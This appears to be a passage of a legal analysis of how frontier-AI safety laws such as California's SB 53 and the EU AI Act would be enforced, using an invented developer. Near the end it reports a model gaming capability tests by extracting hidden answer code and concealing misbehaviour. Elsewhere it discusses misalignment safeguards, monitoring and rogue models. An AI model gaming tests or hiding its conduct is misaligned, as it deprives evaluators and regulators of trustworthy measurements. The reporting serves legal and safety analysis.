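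Employees can bring a different claim, for retaliation. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A report to a newspaper does not qualify. Most of the company's other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

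Suppose the hypothetical developer fires an engineer who told the attorney general about the missing evaluation. She must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her firing. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. She can ask for an interim order, such as one restoring her job. The judge must consider whether her dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and an order stays in force while the company appeals. If she wins, she can recover her lawyers' fees, but the court would not order the evaluation because her suit is about her job.

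Illinois prohibits similar retaliation, but its frontier act does not include California's rules on proof, interim orders and fees. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

### The Commission and everyone else in Europe

In the European Union, Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. National authorities supervise many of the products built with AI, and can ask the Commission to step in if they are worried about a developer's compliance with the rules on models.

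This weakens the complaint right that the act gives the public. Under Article 85, anyone who thinks a company has broken the act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it does not owe the complainant a decision and cannot itself enforce the rules on models. Article 89 lets a "downstream provider", a company that builds a model into its own product, complain to the AI Office with a reasoned account of the facts and the relevant rules. A Lisbon company whose medical software runs on the invented developer's model could use Article 89, but a patient in Lisbon could not.

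Consumer organisations may have more power than either. An amendment in the AI Act brought it under the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets organisations approved by a member state sue on behalf of consumers. An organisation seeking an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was careless, but it must show an infringement that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. A misleading safety claim to subscribers fits that description more easily than a remote risk to the whole population.

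Individuals and competitors might also sue directly under the act. In *Muñoz* (C-253/00, 2002), a Spanish grape grower complained that British traders were selling a variety of grape under the wrong names, contrary to an EU regulation on fruit labelling. The English court had found that the regulation gave the grower no right to sue, but the European Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce it against a competitor in a civil court. The court reasoned that such suits make the rules more effective and supplement the work of public inspectors.

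The AI Act is also a regulation, so a rival laboratory could make the same argument about the duty to evaluate a model. A developer would answer that the Commission's exclusive role leaves no room for national judges. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has an article on cooperation with national courts, which suggests that its drafters expected private suits even though the Commission is its sole enforcer too. The AI Act has no such article, though its preamble says that the right to complain does not replace existing remedies. A claim might succeed over a precise duty, such as publishing a summary of training data, but a judge would be more reluctant to decide whether a developer had reduced systemic risks enough.

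A new Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for injured people in the EU to claim compensation. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A court must presume that a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Lawyers will probably argue over whether the AI Act's rules on models count as such requirements.

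### What the invented developer could owe

Under SB 53, the skipped evaluation is probably one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If the developer also left a false claim of compliance on its website and then misreported the evaluators' role when it released the model, the attorney general could argue for three violations and $3 million, which the company earns in about 13 hours.

The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $2 billion in turnover, the maximum is $60 million, or about 11 days of revenue. But the AI Act does not require an outside evaluator, so the Commission could fine the developer only if it had released the model in Europe and its own testing was inadequate, or if it had broken another rule.

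| Law | Ceiling | Who imposes it | The invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | $1 million per violation | A court, at the attorney general's request | $1 million, or $3 million for three violations |
| **California UCL** | $2,500 per violation | A court, at a public prosecutor's request | Depends on how the court counts |
| **New York RAISE Act, from 2027** | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | A court, at the attorney general's request | $7 million if it committed the same three violations there |
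| **Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028** | As New York | As New York | As New York |
| **EU AI Act** | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission | $60 million |

The UCL's penalty for each violation is small, but the total could be the largest. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If the invented developer had sent 100,000 California customers a false assurance about the evaluation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. If nobody outside the company relied on the promise, the UCL would add very little.

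SB 53's cap alone would barely deter this company. If waiting for the evaluators would have delayed the release by a week and cost 5 percent of that week's revenue, the company would have lost about $1.9 million, nearly twice the penalty for skipping the evaluation. An injunction that held up the release would worry the managers more, and so might the publicity.

### Who decides the amount

The Commission investigates a developer, decides whether it broke the rules and sets the fine, all before a judge is involved. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. In most challenges to EU decisions, the court can only annul the decision or leave it in place. But for these fines, Article 101 of the AI Act gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction", so they can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

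Increases are rare, but a company that appeals does risk a higher fine. In 2007 the court recalculated a fine on the chemical company BASF for its part in a cartel over an animal-feed additive. BASF won part of its case, but the court also withdrew a discount for cooperating with the investigation, and the fine rose from €34.97 million to €35.02 million.

A US federal agency with the Commission's powers would face a constitutional problem. An in-house SEC judge found that George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, had misled investors, and the SEC ordered him and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury trial. The majority reasoned that the penalty was meant to punish and that the charge closely resembled fraud, which juries had decided for centuries.

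If Congress let a new AI regulator fine developers for misleading safety statements, those fines would probably fail for the same reason. Fines for exceeding a compute limit would be easier to defend. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the court let an agency impose penalties under workplace-safety rules that had no counterpart in the older judge-made law, and *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it.

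The question mostly doesn't arise under the state AI laws, because attorneys general have to sue for the large penalties. New York's AI office and the Illinois emergency agency can themselves impose a smaller penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that operates without a disclosure statement. They must first give notice and a hearing, and a year of violations would add up to $365,000. The Seventh Amendment does not apply to the states, so a developer contesting that penalty would have to rely on the state constitution. California's Supreme Court rejected such an argument about the UCL in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020). If Bonta sought $250 million from the invented developer under that law, a judge would decide the case without a jury.

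## Reading a technical standard as a judge does

A judge must decide what the promise required before anyone can work out the penalty for the skipped evaluation. That may depend on a technical standard, a written specification of how to build, test or manage something. Most standards come from private committees whose members include engineers from the affected companies, and a company can usually ignore a standard without breaking the law. So a judge has to decide how much legal force a standard has before interpreting it.

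### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Legislators can make a standard mandatory by naming it in a statute. A 2014 EU directive, for example, limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private federation of national standards bodies.

An agency can do the same in a regulation if legislators have given it the power. American lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The agency cites the standard in a rule, and companies must then follow it as if the agency had printed it in full.

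The EU more often keeps the standard voluntary and rewards companies that follow it. Legislators set broad requirements, and the Commission asks a European standards body to fill in the detail. The resulting standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company that doesn't follow it must prove compliance another way.

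A standard with no legal backing can still influence a negligence case, in which a judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. A respected standard is evidence of what careful companies do.

### The cracked floors in Ballymun

The leading European case on interpreting harmonised standards began with a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. James Elliott Construction laid the centre's floors on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked so badly that the building was unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. An Irish court found that pyrite in the rock had caused the damage, and that the rock's sulphur content breached an Irish standard copied from a harmonised one. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a breach could be proved only by the tests named in the standard, done when the rock was delivered.

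In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled that EU judges can interpret a harmonised standard. It held that the standard "forms part of EU law" because the Commission had ordered it, supervised the drafting and published the reference, and because a product's right to the presumption of conformity depended on the standard's wording. This was so even though a private body, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), had written the standard and companies could prove compliance in other ways.

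This did not help Irish Asphalt, because the Court held that the directive behind the standard dealt only with access to the European market and so did not affect Irish contract law. The Irish judges could rely on later tests by other methods and did not have to presume the rock was fit for its purpose.

An AI developer that followed a harmonised standard would likewise be in a strong position against the Commission but a much weaker one against a customer suing for breach of contract. The developer could try to distinguish the case, because the Court stressed that the construction directive aimed only to remove barriers to trade, while the AI Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. But that protective aim is a poor reason to make it harder for an injured person to sue.

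### Who can read the test, and who can reject it

Whether a product meets a legal limit can depend on the test method, as a Dutch dispute over cigarettes shows. Smokers partly block a cigarette's filter with their lips and fingers, and a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking says the ISO method takes too little account of this. In 2018 the foundation and 14 other bodies asked the Dutch product safety authority to order cigarettes off the market if they exceeded the limits under a stricter test called Canadian Intense. According to Courthouse News, a study by the Dutch public health institute found that virtually every filter cigarette on the Dutch market could exceed the limits under more intense testing.

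The authority refused, and the foundation sued. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), a summary of the first ruling, explains that the directive was valid even though the tobacco industry had taken part in writing the ISO methods. The EU had never published those methods in the Official Journal, so they bound manufacturers, who could get them from national standards bodies, but not the general public. If they did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court in Rotterdam had to check whether the methods measured what a cigarette emits when people smoke it as intended. It decided that they did not.

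The case went back to the Court of Justice on appeal, and in April 2026 the foundation lost most of what it had gained. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), everyone in the case by then had access to the ISO standards, so the foundation could not rely on another method. But the same judgment helps the next claimant. The formal ruling, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), requires access that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and the EU has to pay for it.

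The principle of free access came from an earlier case, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024). Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that puts legal documents online, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and nickel. The Commission refused, largely because of copyright. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal, reasoning that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as *James Elliott* had held, and that people must be able to find out what the law is.

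The Court did not decide whether copyright protects standards. CEN and its sister body for electrical standards, CENELEC, stressed this in 2024 (Euronews, 2024) and again after the second cigarette ruling (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). The nonprofits' lawyers, by contrast, predicted "a full reset" of the European standards system. Standards bodies have good reason to worry, because they earn part of their income from selling copies.

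Suppose an EU law required developers to use one named test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Campaigners could read the test for free, but a group with a better test could not use it in court to show that a model exceeded the legal limit. The group would have to persuade the committee while it was drafting the required test, or lobby for a new law.

An ordinary harmonised standard is easier to challenge. Meeting it creates only a presumption that a product complies with the law, and the Commission can still show that the product doesn't. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to the standard, and the Commission can then withdraw it from the Official Journal.

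### The AI Act without its standards

Article 40 of the AI Act offers the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models and to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The presumption has so far been of little use to model developers because, as far as public reporting shows, no harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed by early December 2026. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management and human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. Their joint committee missed its 2025 deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October of that year. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties.

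If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These carry the same presumption of conformity, and a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission would publish them as legislation, so anyone could read them for free.

Developers of general-purpose models have the code of practice instead. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. This is weaker than a presumption, because the Commission need not assume that a company following the code has met its legal duties. Still, a developer that rejects the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and it has no agreed text to measure itself against.

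The Commission judged the present code adequate in August 2025. Most of the largest Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 56 lets the Commission give the code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a type of binding EU legislation. The Court of Justice could then treat the code as part of EU law without much difficulty. It can probably interpret the code already, since it noted in *James Elliott* that it may interpret a measure with no binding effect.

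If the invented developer signed the safety chapter, the missing evaluation would count against it in Europe. A signatory must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or unless it searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that skipped the evaluators without meeting either exception would lose the easiest way of proving compliance, and Article 101 allows the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

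If the developer never signed, the parties would argue about the act's own wording. Article 55 requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer could say its staff used the best available tests, and both sides would need expert witnesses to argue over which tests those were.

### American standards and safe harbours

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU presumption, so a standard's legal force depends on the statute or rule that mentions it. Federal agencies have incorporated thousands of private standards by reference, on subjects from ladders to pressure vessels. An agency can incorporate only a specific edition, so a standards committee cannot change the law by revising the standard. This protects companies from unexpected changes, but the approved edition of an AI standard could be out of date within months.

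The wording of a standard can also affect whether it is enforceable. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces only the mandatory provisions of the standards it incorporates, meaning those that use "shall" or similar language, and not the recommendations.

On that approach, an agency that adopted the best-known American AI guidance unchanged would have little to enforce. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops standards but does not regulate companies, published its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in 2023. The framework lists desirable outcomes under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. One is that in-house experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors" take part in regular assessments. The hypothetical developer could achieve that using only its own staff.

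ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, uses firmer language, and independent auditors can certify a company against it. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and audits itself, so a certificate is evidence that the company has and follows such procedures. It does not establish that any particular model is safe, and a developer could hold one while breaking a specific promise about outside evaluators.

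Some states have made these documents part of a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that meet set conditions. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first enacted, gave a defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Texas has had a similar defence since January 2026 for a company that discovers a violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI.

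SB 53 has no such defence for a developer that breaks its framework. The developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but following them does not excuse a breach. The act does contain a narrow safe harbour for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting rules at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then opt to follow that document, and violates SB 53 if it opts in but does not comply. Federal guidance that is otherwise non-binding could therefore become binding on developers that opt in.

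### Tugboats without radios

Without a safe harbour, a developer accused of negligence will probably argue that it did what the rest of the industry does. American courts have had an answer to that argument since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Radio weather reports would have warned the captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug companies did not supply receivers.

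Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, accepted that common practice usually shows what reasonable care is. But he wrote that it cannot settle the matter, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology. Radio sets were cheap and the weather reports were valuable, so the court found the tugs unseaworthy and their owners liable.

The hypothetical developer would have trouble distinguishing its case from that of the tugs. Outside evaluators were available, and on the earlier assumptions a week's wait would have cost about $1.9 million, a tenth of a percent of its yearly revenue. Other developers' habits would be weak evidence of prudence, since a handful of companies formed them over a few years. A defendant that followed both NIST and ISO would have a better argument, but a jury could still find it careless. All this assumes someone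 has been hurt, because a negligence claim requires an injury.

### When the defendant wrote the standard

SB 53 holds a developer to a text it wrote itself, so a judge has no committee minutes to consult, and other companies' practice gives only limited help in interpreting terms that one company uses in its own way.

Even finding the right text can take care. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. A plaintiff who proved a breach of only the voluntary policy would have to argue that the company had misled people, not that it had broken its statutory framework.

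The best-documented dispute over a framework's meaning concerns OpenAI. On 5 February 2026 the company released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with a safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and lists safeguards for each level. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars the release of a High model without safeguards. OpenAI adopted safeguards against misuse by customers, but the dispute was about misalignment, the danger that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions.

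The disputed passage, which The Decoder reproduced, says that a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could, in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" (the ability to work independently for long periods), undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. It then lists the safeguards, including those "against misalignment", that the company must have "for large-scale internal deployment".

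The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards, arguing that the High rating alone required them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were required only if a High model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

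The watchdog's reading fits the words better. OpenAI required safeguards against misuse for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. If it had wanted a further condition about autonomy, that was the obvious place to put it. OpenAI's better argument is about purpose. The explanation ties the danger to autonomy, and a safeguard has little use where the danger is absent. But OpenAI conceded in its system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and could give readers the watchdog's impression. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

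Even under its own reading of the framework, OpenAI would have to defend its finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. If a judge agreed with the group, OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's use of the model would not help much, because the company acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's requirements for internal deployment.

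In a contract case, a judge may resolve an ambiguity against whoever drafted the text. A company facing a penalty would object that the state should not punish anyone under words with two reasonable meanings. That objection is fair when a legislature chose the words, but much weaker when the company did. SB 53's good-faith exemption could protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, but it does not excuse a failure to comply.

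California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. As far as public reporting shows, he had brought no case over the allegation by early December, and his November suit against OpenAI is based on older laws.

The July attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The attackers had reportedly worked on their own for days. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark, but it concerns later models and does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

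Other critics argued that OpenAI had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which it had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. The definition requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used in the attack may not have been severe enough. Nolan describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, which was true until the end of 2025. If it is the document that OpenAI relies on under SB 53, the company now has a legal duty in California to follow it.

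### Clarifying, revising and reading the invented promise

OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. In court, it would matter whether such an edit clarified the text or changed it. A clarification confirms what the text already meant, so it could help with an earlier release, while a material change applies only from the date the company makes it. A judge would probably ignore the company's label and ask whether a careful reader of the old text would have understood the rule the same way.

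Some frameworks also contain exceptions. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. A judge would treat that exception as part of the text, and to rely on it OpenAI would need to show that a rival had released such a system.

SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change, so it also seems to let the company change its framework privately and tell the public later. The invented developer could claim that its managers dropped the promise on 1 May, skipped the evaluation on 3 May and published the new version on 30 May. The judge would want dated records showing that someone with the authority to make the decision had made it. Even with those records, the old promise would have stayed on the website for four weeks after the managers dropped it, and the attorney general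 could call that a misleading statement about compliance.

Suppose instead that the developer never revised its promise, "An outside organisation will evaluate this model." The developer might argue that the sentence has no deadline and that it plans to bring in evaluators after release. The rest of the framework makes that argument hard to believe, because SB 53 requires the company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. A later evaluation cannot inform that decision or appear in the report due on release day.

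The developer might argue next that a consultant looked over its test results, so an outside organisation did evaluate the model. "Evaluate" is vague enough to allow that argument, so the judge would look at how the company used the word elsewhere in the framework and in reports on its earlier models. If it had always meant weeks of testing with direct access to the model, an afternoon spent reviewing a spreadsheet of results would not count.

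A more cautious lawyer would have added "where practicable" to the promise. The attorney general would then have to prove that an evaluation was practicable, and would need the developer's internal emails about the release schedule to do so.

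## Proving that the duty was broken

Before he files a suit, California's attorney general can demand those emails with an investigative subpoena, and a company that ignores it may have to justify itself to a judge. After he files, discovery lets each side demand documents, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath, though a judge can narrow a demand that would cost more than the case justifies.

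If the promise did not include "where practicable", he would hardly need the emails, because the hypothetical developer's contracts and invoices would show that it never hired an evaluator. The compute threshold would be harder to prove. SB 53 covers the developer only if its training run was large enough or the company intended it to be, and in a civil case he has to show that this is more likely than not.

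### Getting the records

A developer will object that its training logs are trade secrets. This seldom defeats a demand for the logs, but it affects who may read them. Judges issue protective orders that let only the other side's outside lawyers and experts see secret material, or that make them inspect it on a computer with no internet connection. California courts also expect a plaintiff to show a specific need for the secret. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tyre failure asked for the company's rubber formula, and an appeals court refused because they had not shown why their case depended on it. The attorney general could easily show why he needs the logs, because whether the statute applies depends on them. He would find it harder to justify a demand for the model itself.

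Judges have ordered AI companies to produce records on a large scale. In the copyright suits against OpenAI in New York, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that almost all of them were irrelevant.

A company must preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had let employees' chat messages disappear, and he told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt the company. Before anyone threatens to sue, California's SB 53 does little to prevent deletion. It requires developers to keep for five years the full text of documents they publish with redactions, but it does not mention records of computation, so a developer that deletes its cluster logs every 90 days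 may not be breaking any rule.

In the EU, the Commission collects most of the evidence itself. It can appoint independent experts to test the model and fine a developer that gives misleading answers. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) warns that developers outside the code of practice may face more requests for information and model access.

### Experts and the judges who screen them

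Few judges can read a training log, so each side hires an expert. In federal court, the judge first decides whether each expert's method is sound enough for the jury to hear the testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court required judges to screen engineers and other technical witnesses too.

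Many judges applied the test badly. JD Supra's *Clarifying the District Court's "Gatekeeping" Responsibility* describes rulings that left doubts about reliability to the jury when the judge should have resolved them. The rules committee spent six years on a correction, according to its reporter in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Since 1 December 2023, the side offering an expert has had to show that the testimony "more likely than not" rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods.

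Lawyers disagree about how much the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 changed. ALFA International's *The Standards for Admission of Expert Testimony* says the standard is now higher, while RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* treats the amendment as a restatement of the old one. For AI evidence, the requirement that experts reliably apply their methods to the facts probably matters most, because an expert can draw an unsound conclusion from a sound benchmark.

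A suit by California's attorney general under SB 53 would normally stay in state court, where *Daubert* does not apply. California judges screen experts under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). There, a small dental-implant company's expert estimated its lost profits at up to $1 billion by comparing it with the market leaders. The trial judge rejected the estimate as speculative, and the state Supreme Court upheld the ruling. California courts also require that a new scientific technique be generally accepted among specialists. Multiplying chips by seconds is not a new technique, but a benchmark of AI abilities might be, and a developer could then try to exclude the result by showing that researchers dispute how to score it.

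A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint a neutral one. In 1996 the federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the medical evidence. About two years later, they reported that it did not link the implants to disease. A frontier model could become obsolete during a review that long. Neutral experts on training clusters are also scarce, since most people who know the subject work for developers or sell to them.

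Judges can also appoint a special master, an outsider who handles a technical task and reports back. A special master could go through the hypothetical developer's logs and calculate the total, but the judge would still have to decide whether the developer broke the law. In 1997, a judge in an early Microsoft antitrust case asked Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to propose findings on the main legal and factual questions. An appeals court cancelled the appointment.

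### Counting the operations

Both sides' experts would probably start from a formula in the European Commission's guidelines, which works like the earlier estimate for this run: chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips achieved). The Commission puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, slightly below the round figure of 10¹⁵ in that estimate.

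40,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 3.08 × 10²⁶ operations

The run therefore crosses California's threshold at a utilisation of about 32.5 percent, and reasonable assumptions fall on both sides of that figure. In an early guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other models. The Commission's examples assume 50 percent.

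| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Operations | Above California's 10²⁶? | Above the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | Sevilla and colleagues, language models | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 40 percent | Sevilla and colleagues, other models | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 50 percent | European Commission, worked examples | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Logs should replace these assumptions, but a lawyer can easily misread them. The "GPU utilisation" on a common monitoring dashboard is the share of time a chip was doing any work. A chip can show 95 percent on that measure while performing a third of the operations it is capable of. An expert who put 95 percent into the formula would get 2.9 × 10²⁶, an overestimate that cross-examination could expose. The useful records are the scheduler's log, which shows what chips worked on this run and when, and the performance measurements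 engineers take to find out why training is slow.

An expert can also estimate the total without looking at the chips. For many language models, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. For each token, each parameter takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as the token passes through the model, and about four more to work out the adjustments. Suppose the invented model has 800 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under California's threshold. With 21 trillion tokens, it gives 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is over.

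The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, prefers this kind of calculation in its *Issue Brief*, which it considers more precise. It would also accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. In this example, that tolerance could decide whether the law applies.

The experts would then have to agree on what other computing to count. SB 53 includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better answers, and developers often do a great deal of it after the main run. If the hypothetical run averaged 30 percent utilisation, seven and a half days of reinforcement learning on the same chips at the same rate would take the total over the threshold.

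California's text does not specify whether to count the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. The European Commission counts it if the data are private, including samples the developer discarded, but excludes safety testing and failed experiments. A California judge could adopt that approach, but the developer would reply that the legislature listed the activities it wanted to count and left this one out. There is more agreement on arithmetic precision, since the Commission and the Forum would both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

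### How much error a court can accept

In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, and expects the developer to document its assumptions. A reported 9.2 × 10²⁵ could then mean anything from 6.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶. This margin makes no difference to the invented developer in Europe, because its run would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold only if its chips averaged about 3 percent of their peak speed. The margin would matter to a company that reported between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. The Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

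SB 53's compute threshold has no margin of error. If the attorney general's expert estimated the training run at 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations, and the true figure was as likely to be higher as lower, the state would have slightly better than an even chance of being right. That is enough in theory, but most judges would want firmer evidence. Under California's Evidence Code, courts should distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence, which helps the state somewhat. A developer that argued for an assumed 30 percent while holding measured logs would take a serious risk.

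If the developer has deleted its logs but rented its chips, the data centre's operator may still have monitoring data. *FLOP around and find out* estimates a training run's operations from the chips' power draw, memory use and the traffic between them. The median error was 10.4 percent on sample runs, but rose to about 25 percent on runs the author designed to evade measurement, as a cheating company might. In the worst case, the estimate missed 41 percent of the operations, which would make a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ look like 7.3 × 10²⁵. A known error rate helps an expert satisfy *Daubert*, but this one is too large to settle a case so close to the threshold.

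California's legislators seem to have anticipated some of this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether people outside the company can verify who is covered, according to the provisions reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

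### Proving what a model can do

Many safety frameworks depend on a model's abilities, which are much harder to measure than its training compute. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

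METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares these results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds barefoot and more than 3,000 in boots. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

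Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. A plaintiff with only these figures would lose. A federal judge would probably not let an expert testify that the horizon was 270 hours, because the organisation that took the measurement does not stand by it. But a court does not need an exact measurement when every plausible value is on the same side of the limit. If the limit were four hours, the plaintiff would have a good case, since all three estimates and the bottom of the lowest interval are above it.

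An expert can explain how a model cheated on a test, but the judge has to decide how to treat the cheating, because that depends on what the law measures. If the law uses the time horizon to measure how much skilled work a model can do, a stolen answer should not count. If legislators were worried about hacking, a model that breaks into the answer key has shown some of the ability that concerned them.

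The judge could still use METR's tests to find that the model cheated and how it did so. METR also reported, partly from incidents that OpenAI had shared, that the model concealed misbehaviour, so OpenAI could hardly claim not to have known. OpenAI would point to METR's view that the model was not far beyond its competitors and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. But METR could not rely on its own measurement, so it based that view on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI.

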